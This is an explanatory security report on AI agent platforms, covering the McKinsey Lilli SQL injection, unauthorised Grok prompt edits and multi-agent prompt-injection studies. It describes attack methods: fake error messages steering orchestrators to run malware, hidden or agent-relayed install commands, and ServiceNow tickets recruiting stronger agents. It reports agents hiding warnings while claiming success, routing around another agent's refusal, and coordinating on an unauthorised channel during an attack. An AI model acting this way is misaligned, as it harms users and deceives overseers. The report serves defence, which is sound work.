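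Lilli is an AI assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its own staff, who use it to search the firm's research and discuss client work. CodeWall is a start-up that sells automated security testing. Its *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how CodeWall's AI agent got into Lilli's database without a login on 28 February 2026. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack took two hours and used $20 worth of tokens.

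The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's routes, 22 of which required no login. One of those 22 saved users' searches to the database with a command in SQL, the language most databases use. Lilli correctly kept the search terms separate from the command, but it copied each term's field name, a label such as "date" or "topic", directly from the caller's request into the command. A caller could therefore write part of the command, an attack known as SQL injection. Lilli should have accepted only field names from a fixed list.

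CodeWall says this gave its agent access to 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts, 728,000 files and 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches. It also lists 95 model configurations, which showed the instructions and limits McKinsey had set for its models.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), issued on 11 March, confirms that a researcher reported a vulnerability and that the firm fixed it within hours. McKinsey says its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The statement does not mention the number of messages or the system prompts.

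So the flaw almost certainly existed, but its extent is less certain. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), an independent commentary, argues that CodeWall does not clearly distinguish between data it could have reached, data it opened and data it took. CodeWall published no evidence for its counts, which could be of rows in a table rather than messages the agent read. If so, CodeWall's claim that the messages were reachable and McKinsey's claim that nobody had accessed client data could both be true.

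The figure of 46.5 million messages is also rather high for the usage CodeWall reports. At 500,000 prompts a month, with one answer to each, Lilli would have needed almost four years to reach it, but McKinsey launched Lilli only in 2023. However, CodeWall gives the monthly figure as a minimum, and the database may count other messages too, so the mismatch is only a reason to treat the total with caution.

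The claim about files is disputed. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* quotes a person close to McKinsey as saying that the files were stored separately and were "never at risk". By this account, CodeWall had only a list of file names. CodeWall writes that the database also held download addresses, but does not report opening any files through them. The names themselves could be sensitive, since a spreadsheet's name may reveal that a client is planning a takeover.

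### Whether anyone could have changed Lilli's prompts

CodeWall's most serious claim is that an attacker could have rewritten Lilli's system prompts, because they were in the same database and the flaw allowed writing. The attacker might have instructed Lilli to give bad financial advice, or to include confidential information in answers that consultants would then send to clients. CodeWall does not claim to have changed a prompt, and McKinsey has not publicly said whether an attacker could have done so.

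CodeWall's post reports that its agent found 95 model configurations, but does not say how many of them the agent could have changed. Later accounts are less careful. The Stack quotes a security director at another company on "95 writable system prompts", and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* repeats the number as fact.

The claim is still plausible. The vulnerable route was built to write searches to the database, so it must have had some write permission. That permission may have extended to the prompts, depending on which database account the route used, but neither side has published those details. Price also told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had read and amended CodeWall's post before publication. If so, they had a chance to object to the claim, which counts slightly in its favour.

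CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". The independent commentary rightly calls this too absolute, because a company can log changes to its database and keep old versions of its prompts. A company that does neither would probably notice the change only from the assistant's behaviour.

### METR's transcript viewer

In early May 2026, somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, perhaps to get access to advanced models. The warning came after the theft of METR's API key, but METR does not say the same people were responsible. The attackers used agents to look for weaknesses automatically. They tried stolen passwords, scanned new services as they appeared and sent deceptive messages to staff.

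Around the same time, METR was running a public website where visitors could read transcripts of its evaluations. The website included a tool for querying the database, which by default returned only public data. A bug let a visitor bypass that restriction and read unpublished evaluation data.

At worst, this should have exposed unpublished results from publicly available models, but METR had also loaded some sensitive model data into the database by mistake. METR counts as sensitive the output of private models and transcripts that include hidden chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model company does not show its customers. Exposing this data therefore took two errors, one in the tool's restriction and one in choosing what to load.

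An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. METR took the tool offline and paid him a reward.

METR believes that the attackers did not obtain the sensitive data. They had sent requests to the query tool only in passing, and METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. METR considers it highly unlikely that they took the transcripts, because they would have had to find and exploit the bug, identify the sensitive material and download it, all without causing a single error message. After the warning, METR switched off nearly all its public services. A few days later it put the query tool back online without noticing the bug, which gave the attackers another opportunity, but METR reports that they made no further attempt on the tool.

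These are good reasons to think this group failed. They are weaker evidence about other visitors, because METR's argument is mostly about the group it was watching, and the researcher's discovery proves that an outsider could find the bug. METR has since extended its logging of database queries, which suggests that its earlier records were less complete than it wanted.

METR had to consider whether someone had copied its transcripts, but the tool was read-only, so METR had no reason to fear that someone had used it to falsify them.

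### Separate stores and narrower permissions

METR now runs its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems. This is safer than a filter on a shared database, because a filter has to work on every request. If the public database contains only published transcripts, a visitor who gets around the filter finds nothing new. However, separation would not have corrected METR's loading error, because someone could still copy a sensitive transcript into the public database. The program that copies transcripts should therefore check each one first.

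A control server needs a similar division between prompts and messages. Agents write messages constantly, while an operator may change a system prompt once a week. If both are in one database, every route that saves a message is a possible way to the prompts, as CodeWall alleges of Lilli. With the prompts in a separate store that the message routes cannot reach, an attacker who takes over a message route can still damage the messages but cannot change the agents' standing instructions. The separate store should also keep every earlier version, so that the operator can see what changed and restore it. (Whether outsiders may read the prompts is a separate question.)

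The operator should grant permission to write separately from permission to read, and as narrowly as the job allows. Lilli's search route only needed to add entries to a list of searches. A worker agent likewise needs to add its own reports but not to edit another worker's. It can correct a mistake by sending a new message, which leaves the original available for comparison.

These permissions offer less protection if the readable data includes credentials, as Moltbook's did. A server only has to recognise its own agents' tokens, so instead of the tokens it can store cryptographic fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the tokens that cannot practically be turned back into them. If Moltbook had done this, anyone who read its database would have found 1.5 million codes that could not be used as tokens. This method does not work for provider keys, because the server has to send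 the actual key to the model company.

### Secrets in transcripts

Agents also put credentials in their messages. Moltbook's private conversations contained OpenAI keys, whose owners presumably thought nobody else would see them. A control server can scan each message and replace anything that looks like a key. It has to do this before saving the message anywhere, including logs and backups, because each copy would otherwise need to be cleaned separately.

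Such scans work well for keys with a recognisable format. They will miss a password that a developer mentions in an ordinary sentence, and they could not have identified METR's sensitive transcripts, which were dangerous because of the model that produced them. Scanning is therefore a backup to keeping keys away from agents.

The server should leave a fingerprint in place of each key it removes. If a transcript leaks or a key turns up in the wrong place, an investigator can then work out which key it was and who needs to replace it.

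### A recorded origin for each message

Moltbook had no way to verify whether a post came from an AI agent or from a person with a simple script. Wiz found that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. This flaw is more serious on a control server than on a social network, because an orchestrator that can't verify who wrote a report may act on one written by an attacker.

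The server should identify each message's sender from the login, as with the names in Paperclip's audit log. It should also record where the content came from, so that the orchestrator's software can be more cautious with text such as a worker's summary of a public issue ticket, which contains a stranger's words. At METR, a label naming the model behind each transcript would have let the copying program automatically reject output from private models.

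Someone who can edit a message database can change a message's text and leave the original author's name on it, as Wiz did with a Moltbook post. To detect such changes, the sender or the server can sign each message with a key stored outside the database, and the recipient's software can check the signature before it passes the text to the model.

A message with a valid signature can still be unsafe, because a worker that has followed an outsider's instruction will also sign the false report it sends.

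### How long to keep messages

Deleting old messages limits what an attacker can copy. At the usage CodeWall reports, a 90-day limit on chat history would have left about 3 million messages in Lilli's database instead of 46.5 million. Consultants would have lost their older conversations, but they could have saved the useful ones elsewhere.

Short retention also makes attacks harder to investigate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages there. METR published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. If a server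 had automatically deleted the messages after 30 days, the investigators would have lost much of the evidence before they finished.

The same summary reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Keeping every record is therefore not enough if nobody can tell which are genuine. A control server would also have to watch for channels other than its own, because messages that agents post on an unauthorised board are not in the official store.

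The LiteLLM attacker used a key 136 days after it leaked. An operator who deletes all records after 90 days would by then have none from the time of the leak. But keeping the full text of every record for years means that one break-in can expose years of confidential work.

Operators can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the text and the record of events for different periods. The example company might use the following arrangement, with illustrative periods.

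| Record | Where the company keeps it | For how long | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of current messages | The server's working database | 30 days after the task ends | Shows exactly what the agents read and wrote |
| Text of older messages | An archive that the server can add to but not read | One year | Shows the same, once two people approve access |
| Sender, recipient, time and fingerprint of each message | A separate log that the server can add to but not edit | Three years | Shows who sent what to whom, and whether a surviving copy is genuine |

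An attacker who takes over the server can then read only recent messages, while the investigator has a year's worth. The archive is still a target, and a company with very sensitive conversations might prefer to do without it. That company could no longer examine older prompt injections, because an investigator needs the text of a message to see what instruction an agent followed, and that text can't be recovered from a fingerprint, which only confirms that a message is genuine.

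The company also needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an attack. The people responsible should be able to do this without the control server, since an attacker who controls the server could otherwise let scheduled deletion destroy the evidence.

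## Unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt from inside xAI

CodeWall claimed only that an outsider could have changed Lilli's system prompts. Somebody actually changed the live system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company xAI runs on the social network X, and did so without permission twice in three months. As far as anyone outside can tell, both changes came from inside the company, and both times X's users noticed first.

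### An instruction to ignore Musk's critics

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), it soon named Musk in several conversations as the biggest spreader of misinformation. Then a user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print the instructions it was following. eWeek reports that the printout included a rule to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

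Chatbots sometimes invent instructions when a user asks for their prompt, but Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, confirmed that this instruction was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out. The company did not say when the instruction had taken effect, but Grok 3 was only about a week old, so it was probably in place for a few days at most.

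Babuschkin added that code reviewers had missed the change, apparently while checking a larger update. The new rule therefore went through review, which seems to conflict with his statement that the employee asked nobody. Perhaps the reviewers approved the update without noticing that one sentence.

### South Africa in every answer

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on X. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI described the change only as one that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

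When users asked Grok about video games, baseball and HBO, it replied with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim that Musk has often promoted. Computer scientist Jen Golbeck got the same response to a photo from a dog show. She said the answers made nearly identical points whatever the question (Newsday, 2025), and concluded that somebody had hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear far too often.

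Grok's own output suggested another explanation. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that Grok described an instruction to accept the claim as real and to mention it even in answers to unrelated questions. If that was the instruction, the off-topic answers were intended. But unlike in February, xAI has not confirmed the wording, and a model's description of its own prompt is weak evidence by itself.

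Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour lasted several hours on Wednesday and had apparently stopped by Thursday. xAI did not say when it ended. On Thursday, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, which xAI later attributed to the same unauthorised change. If xAI is right, some of the altered instructions may have stayed in use for a day after the first fixes.

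xAI published its explanation late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change. It admitted that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI also restored the previous version of the prompt.

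### Whether either change was malicious

Babuschkin gave the only public account of the motive for the February change. He said the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help. If so, the employee broke the rules with good intentions. No outsider has confirmed this account, and xAI had an obvious interest in blaming one person's misjudgment for a change that protected its owner.

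Even less is known about the May change. VentureBeat notes that xAI gave no name or technical details, and says the change could have been a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's protest or a failed experiment. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* points out that xAI's statement implies an insider but doesn't say that an employee made the change. Newsday attributes it to an employee, which is the natural reading because xAI promised new checks on employees, but the statement would also fit an outsider using an employee's login.

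Gizmodo guesses, based on Musk's known opinions, that he was the insider. Grok generated a reply to one user that blamed a "rogue employee" and a reply to another that said Musk would not have needed to sneak around. Neither reply is evidence, because nothing suggests that Grok had access to what xAI's investigators had found.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish malice in either case. The bypassed review in May makes an honest mistake less likely, but people also skip reviews because they are in a hurry. Even the claim that the changes were unauthorised comes from xAI itself.

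### The same edit in a swarm

Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide*, said it is hard to make a language model spread one person's ideology quickly, but that changing the system prompt could do it. An insider who can edit the prompt doesn't need access to the training data or the model itself.

Grok's users could ignore a strange answer, but the agents in the company with 20 workers act on their prompt. An insider might imitate the February edit by telling them to disregard any warning about a particular software package, and all 20 could then install that package in their repositories.

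Checks between agents would help little if the checking agents inherited the same line in their prompts. Suppose two independent reviewing agents each miss a bad package one time in 20, so both miss it one time in 400. If their shared prompt includes an instruction to overlook the package and they follow it, both miss it every time, and the orchestrator treats their agreement as confirmation.

The company might also take longer to notice an unauthorised edit to a swarm working on private code, because no members of the public would see the swarm's output or ask for its instructions. Grok's May edit produced absurd answers in public, and the less obvious February edit was discovered because a user asked for the instructions.

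Restoring the old prompt would not complete the repair, because workers that are already running may keep the altered prompt until the server restarts them. The operator also has to inspect what those workers did while using it. If 20 workers each finish a task every half hour, an edit that lasts six hours affects 240 tasks.

### Why a login doesn't stop an insider

If an employee made the May change with his own account, a stronger password or a second login step would not have stopped him, because the server would have identified him correctly and let him in. Authentication still has some value against insiders, because it ties a change to an account and may deter people who don't want colleagues to know what they did. But it cannot distinguish a useful edit from a harmful one by the same person.

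Narrow permissions reduce the number of people who can change a prompt, but somebody must still be able to change it. The server therefore has to require something that one person cannot supply alone, most commonly a second person's approval. This principle is called separation of duties.

### Which defences would have worked at xAI

According to Babuschkin, xAI already had a second-person review in February, but it failed. It would have been more effective if reviewers had seen the prompt change by itself, with the old and new wording side by side, because a sentence that protects the company's owner from criticism is easy to miss in a large update. In May, a more careful reviewer would have made no difference because no reviewer saw the change. Approval is also a weak safeguard if the reviewer cannot safely refuse, for instance because the owner requested the change.

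The May change is a reason to deploy prompts through a single path. Only a release program should have permission to write to the store of live prompts, and it should accept only text with a recorded approval. xAI's statement implies that somebody could change the live prompt without going through such a program.

A third failure showed that this path has to cover every source of instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI updated code upstream of the Grok bot on the night of 7 July 2025, and Grok began posting replies with Nazi references. xAI described this as a faulty update, not an unauthorised change. Willison (2025) reproduces the instructions that the Grok team blamed, including one to not be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. A check on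 the main prompt file alone could have missed these lines. A control server should compare all the standing instructions with the approved version as it sends them to the model.

With signed prompts, the release program adds a cryptographic signature to each approved prompt, and the server starts an agent only if its prompt has a valid signature. This would have blocked the May edit, unless the person who made it could also sign prompts, but not the February edit, which had passed review and so would have been signed.

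Keeping numbered versions of the system prompt makes a bad change quick to reverse, though it doesn't prevent one. It also helps in emergencies, when people have the best excuse to bypass review. An operator can let one person on duty restore any earlier approved version immediately, and require two people for new wording.

An administrator who alone holds the signing key can approve his own changes. Divided custody prevents this by splitting the key so that, for example, any two of three holders must act together. The third holder improves availability. If each holder is independently unreachable 10% of the time, a scheme that needs both of two holders cannot sign 19% of the time, while one that needs any two of three cannot sign 2.8% of the time. The holders should keep their shares on separate devices, since the attacker who published the malicious LiteLLM release in October satisfied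 a two-person rule with two stolen tokens. Divided custody would have helped in May only if xAI's server had also rejected unsigned prompts.

A log that administrators cannot alter would not have stopped either change. It would have shown xAI which account made the May edit, and may have done so, but xAI has not published its investigation's findings. The log is more useful if it alerts several people to every prompt change, so that users aren't the first to find out, but someone must be awake to read an alert sent at 3:15 a.m. Having a monitoring team doesn't guarantee a quick response either. The July update stayed active for 16 hours, according to NDTV's *We Deeply Apologise*, less than two months after xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring.

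Revoking access when staff leave would not have prevented the February change, because the employee who made it still worked at xAI. Nothing suggests that a former employee made the May change either. Operators should still revoke access on the day someone leaves and replace any shared keys that person could have copied, because closing an account does not disable those keys.

### The dispute over secret prompts

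xAI's decision to publish its prompts went against the usual practice. Of the major AI companies that *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* checked, only xAI and Anthropic had made theirs public. Microsoft had instructed its Bing chatbot to keep its internal name, "Sydney", a secret, and users extracted the instruction anyway.

Those who want prompts kept confidential argue that prompts show attackers how a system works. The security company F5 compares a leaked prompt to leaked source code in its training page *Module 7*. A prompt may reveal which database a tool uses, which roles have special permissions or which requests the model should refuse. FINOS lists prompt extraction as a threat for similar reasons.

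OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* accepts that such details help attackers but advises operators not to treat a prompt as a secret or a security control. In its example, a bank chatbot's prompt mentions a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. If the model enforces the limit, an attacker who learns the rule can try to persuade the model to ignore it, but if the bank's payment system enforces it, reading the prompt helps the attacker little. OWASP adds that an attacker can almost certainly work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the application and reading its answers.

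OWASP has the better argument about what an operator should rely on. A worker's prompt should contain no passwords, and the control server should enforce every limit that matters. Keeping the prompt private may still slow an attacker down, because someone who knows the exact names of a worker's tools can write a more convincing malicious instruction.

xAI published its prompts for a different reason, which was to let outsiders check on the company. In a post that he later deleted, Babuschkin wrote that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked Grok to do. In February this openness was incomplete, because the prompt itself told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin called that a precaution against including the prompt in answers by accident. Users got the text out all the same, and so exposed the change.

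The later publication on GitHub was less reliable. Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the instructions blamed for the July failure was missing from the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Without automatic updates, an insider could change the real prompt and leave the public copy untouched.

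Even an accurate copy of the system prompt would not reveal every kind of interference. In April 2025, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way.

The company with 20 workers could get much of the benefit without publishing anything, by showing the live prompts, and every change to them, to all its engineers. An insider would then have to get an edit past many colleagues.

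### A key posted by mistake

On 13 July 2025, Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), uploaded a script called "agent.py" to GitHub that contained a private xAI key. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that the key gave access to at least 52 of xAI's language models. The newest model was four days old, so either the key was created after that model or its access expanded whenever xAI added a model.

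Elez apparently meant no harm, like the METR researcher whose private dashboard exposed a key. He published a credential by accident and changed nothing on xAI's systems, but anyone who copied the key could have used the models with his access.

The defences that suit the May change to Grok do little against a leak like Elez's. He didn't need a colleague's approval to upload a file to his own repository, and signing a prompt doesn't protect a key. Scanning the file for keys before the upload could have stopped the mistake, and a key with a narrower scope or a short lifetime would have limited the damage. The remedy was also simpler, since xAI only had to revoke the key. It had not done so when KrebsOnSecurity published its report the next day, although the repository was already gone.

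xAI had been slow with an earlier leak as well. The security company GitGuardian automatically alerted the person who had exposed another xAI key on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly, according to an earlier article by KrebsOnSecurity (2025). It gave access to at least 60 models, some apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. That article describes the person as a member of xAI's technical staff, while the July article calls the same person a DOGE employee. In either case, the alert went to someone who did not act on it for 59 days. Such alerts should also go to whoever can revoke the key.

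### How little is known about insiders

Little has been published about insiders attacking agent platforms. The two Grok changes are unusually well documented, but almost everything known about their cause comes from xAI. In August 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* still gave only the company's explanation for the May 2025 change. Outsiders caused the new incident the article reports, by putting false accusations against Musk in their X profiles and getting Grok to repeat them.

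Whether 2026 has had an insider case depends on whether tenants count as insiders. The attacker who ran other users' Langflow flows in June was a tenant, but there is no sign that he worked for the company running the server.

These few cases are poor evidence that insider attacks are rare. Grok posted its altered answers in public, so xAI had little choice but to explain them. If an employee quietly edits the prompt of a private swarm, the company may never find out, and if it does, it can deal with the matter internally.

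## Experiments in which one injected agent steers the others

Whoever changed Grok's system prompt needed access to xAI's systems. An outsider without such access may influence a whole swarm if one of its workers reads text the outsider wrote, because the worker reports to the orchestrator and the orchestrator acts on the report.

Suppose a stranger files an issue on one of the example company's public repositories. He writes that the new logging library works only after someone runs a setup program, which is his malware. The worker that reads the issue has no permission to run outside programs, so it repeats the claim in its report. The orchestrator, which can assign work on all 40 repositories, then tells other workers to run the program.

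The stranger's text gains authority as agents pass it on. A worker reports the stranger's claim as a finding, and the orchestrator then turns that finding into an assignment. Each message comes from the agent named as its sender, so an identity check passes. Nothing checks whether the worker established the fact itself or copied it from a place where anyone can write. This path requires no mistake in the server's code, unlike the Paperclip flaw that let an agent run commands on the server.

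### Error messages that send the work elsewhere

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) studied injected text that imitates an error message in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. Orchestrators use status reports and errors to decide which agent should act next. When a worker meets an obstacle, a useful orchestrator looks for a way around it, and the attack exploits this.

In the simplest version, a user asks the system to open a file. The file contains a false error message, which makes it look as if the system has to run the file before reading it. The file-reading agent passes the message to the orchestrator, which tells an agent that can execute code to run the file. No part of the system checks whether the error came from the operating system or from the file's text.

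The researchers tried this on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, although CrewAI worked only with the OpenAI models. In the main test, a web page led the system to download and open a malicious file. They ran each pairing of model and orchestrator 60 times and counted how often the system tried to run a program that would have given the attacker remote control. A modified executor recorded each attempt without running the program.

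The paper gives average success rates of 45 to 64%, but it appears to have swapped AutoGen's averages for this test with those for a test that used a local file. Averaging the model-by-model results gives higher success rates of 67%, 70% and 77% for AutoGen's three orchestrators.

GPT-4o never ran such a program when a user asked for it directly, but after reading the malicious page, the system did so in 58 to 90% of runs, depending on the orchestrator. Older injection texts, most of which order the model to drop its task and do something else, succeeded in at most 1% of runs. The false error seems to work because it looks like a problem the model is supposed to solve.

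Some agents noticed the danger, but this did not always protect the system. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but reported success without mentioning them to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. An agent's refusal could also fail to stop the attack, because the orchestrator could treat it as another obstacle to work around. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program, so the file-reading agent wrote its own version and a third agent ran it.

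OpenAI and Google have since replaced all four models, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a current system would fail. Results also varied widely between frameworks. MetaGPT ran the attacker's program in about half the web tests but in only 3% of those with a local file. Triedman and his colleagues used default settings and tested no defences, and the agents could run code without a person's approval. The basic method does not depend on one laboratory's setup, though. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) introduced demonstrations in which attackers take over the flow of work between agents.

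### Requests from a fellow agent

The receiving model might also be less careful with other agents, and so follow an instruction from an orchestrator that it would refuse from a stranger. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested this in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) with 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4.

The researchers tried three ways of getting each model to install malware on a test computer. In the first, a user asked for it directly. In the second, a document contained the request in text too small and pale for a person to notice. In the third, an agent without command-line access read the document and passed the command to a second agent that had access. The researchers used six versions of the malicious prompt, with up to three runs of each, and called a model vulnerable if any run succeeded.

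By that rule, every model counted as vulnerable to a request from another agent. A model that failed once in 18 attempts would have received the same label as one that failed every time, so the per-prompt results are more informative. The table gives approximate totals calculated from those results.

| Where the command came from | Models that ran it at least once | Share of prompts that worked | Claude 4 Opus | Llama 4 |
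|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user | 17 of 18 | About 74% | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Hidden text in a document | 15 of 18 | About 58% | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | About 81% | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Across all the models, a request from an agent was only slightly more effective than one from a user. The difference was much larger for the models that resisted best. Llama 4 was the only one that refused the user every time, but it obeyed another agent on four of the six prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro never followed the instructions in the document but obeyed an agent on five of the six.

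Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to other agents than to people. They may be right, but the experiment changed more than the sender. The second agent was told in its system prompt that other agents would call on it to complete operations. The command also lacked the urgent, bullying text that surrounded it in the other tests, where models may have refused because that text looked suspicious.

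Operators are at risk under either explanation. If models trust each other too much, a worker will obey a deceived orchestrator. If they judge by tone, the first agent hides the attack when it rewrites a stranger's hostile text as a polite request. A safety test in which a person types the hostile text would then miss the danger, because in a real attack the second agent receives only the polite version.

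Model companies have released newer versions of most of these systems since July 2025, so the 100% figure should not be used for today's models. The agents also had only a short system prompt with the instruction to work "efficiently and securely", and many operators would write a more specific one.

### Labels that decide whom the orchestrator trusts

An orchestrator with several workers must choose which one gets a job and whose report to believe. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents' names affect those choices. The study appeared in September and used GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, among other models, all much newer than those in the other two studies.

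One experiment used 1,890 tasks based on 30 dangerous situations, such as a malicious add-on, a web page with injected instructions or a poisoned memory. In each task, an orchestrator works with four subagents. Three serve the user, and the fourth has a hidden goal of ignoring the risk, carrying out the attack or gaining more authority. This setup is a reasonable stand-in for a swarm in which an outsider has injected one worker.

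The researchers ran the tasks on 16 systems, each combining one of eight models with one of three agent programs (OpenCode, OpenClaw or Pi), and obtained 27,826 valid runs. The agent program gives the orchestrator a list of its subagents. Labels on the list, which were false in some tasks, may show which model each subagent uses, whether that model is a top or cheaper version, and whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family.

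In one run, a user wanted to free disk space with an installed cleaning tool, which an attacker had altered to delete every cache folder. The orchestrator gave the job to a subagent that was labeled as belonging to the orchestrator's model family but came from a different one. The subagent that did belong to the orchestrator's family only inspected the tool. A third subagent checked the work after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success.

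Orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were correct and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which the risky answer determined the action rose much less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. These figures may exaggerate the effect of the labels, because in the paper's printed examples the set of models behind the labels also changes.

The study's best-known figure is that orchestrators still acted on the risky answer in 72.0% of cases where another subagent contradicted it, with a range of 48% to 100% across the 16 systems. The risky agent kept its authority after a contradiction in only 760 runs, about 3% of the total, and in most runs no other agent contradicted it.

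Consulting more agents gave limited protection. When the orchestrator had to consult all four and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%. The risk spread further in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected its course before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it did so later. Once a harmful action was complete, the damage remained in 96.1% of cases.

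The software between the agents also affected what information reached the orchestrator. The orchestrator could see a safer answer in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode but in only 20.0% under OpenClaw, even when OpenClaw had started every subagent it requested. A control server is responsible for delivering reports, so if it loses or shortens them, a review can fail even when the reviewing agent does its work well.

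Mao and colleagues tested three defences with a single model, Minimax-M3. The first hid the labels, the second proved to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine, and the third forced a check before any change to the files. The table shows the harm score at the end of a task, where higher is worse.

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hidden labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
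| Proof that labels are genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before any change | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

The researchers recommend hiding the labels, which improved 20 of the 24 results they measured across the three programs. Most of those results concern how the orchestrator reasoned and which checks it made. Final harm fell under OpenClaw but rose slightly under the other two, so the evidence for this defence is weaker than the 20 improvements suggest.

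Proving that the labels were genuine made the harm worse in all three programs, though only trivially under OpenClaw. A genuine label shows which model an agent uses but not what the agent has read, so proof may give an injected agent more credibility than it deserves. A control server still has to verify which agent sent each message, but it can do so without showing the orchestrator a brand name next to every report.

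Another language model assigned these scores. It agreed well, but far from perfectly, with human experts on 96 runs, so differences of a point or less in the table may mean nothing.

### A ServiceNow ticket that recruited a stronger agent

Companies run IT helpdesks and other internal services on ServiceNow's platform, which offers AI agents through its Now Assist feature. On 19 November 2025, the security company AppOmni announced that an ordinary user could make those agents act against an administrator.

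Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research, set up an account that could file helpdesk tickets but not read other people's. He filed a ticket containing an instruction to copy the text of a confidential ticket into his own. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent could read tickets but had no tools to change them, so Now Assist searched for one that did. It found a record-management agent, which copied the confidential text to a place where Costello's account could read it.

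The agents ran with the administrator's permissions, which covered both tickets. AppOmni explains that Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever starts the conversation. The platform did not check whether whoever wrote the instruction was allowed to read the confidential ticket. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, this time involving a second agent whose name the attacker did not need to know.

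In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

Default settings let the agents find each other. Agents that a company deployed to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team, and each new agent was visible to the others. The ticket-sorting agent could therefore call on the record-management agent even if no administrator had decided that it should.

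ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended and, according to The Hacker News (2025), updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. The reply is correct in that no agent exceeded its permissions and customers could change every setting involved. But ServiceNow chose the defaults, and its reply leaves customers to change them, though many will not read the new documentation. A safer default would hide a new agent from others until someone connects them.

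AppOmni advises customers to put agents with different duties in separate teams and to require a person's approval before an agent changes records or sends email. Costello notes that the attack works only when the powerful agent's tools run without such approval. A company that required approval would have had a good chance of stopping the attack if the administrator read the request before approving it.

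AppOmni launched a product for monitoring these agents on the same day, so it had a reason to dramatize the finding. It demonstrated the attack on its own installation and reported neither a success rate nor any real victims. The finding is separate from a software flaw in Now Assist and a related interface. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow patched that flaw and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before the fix.

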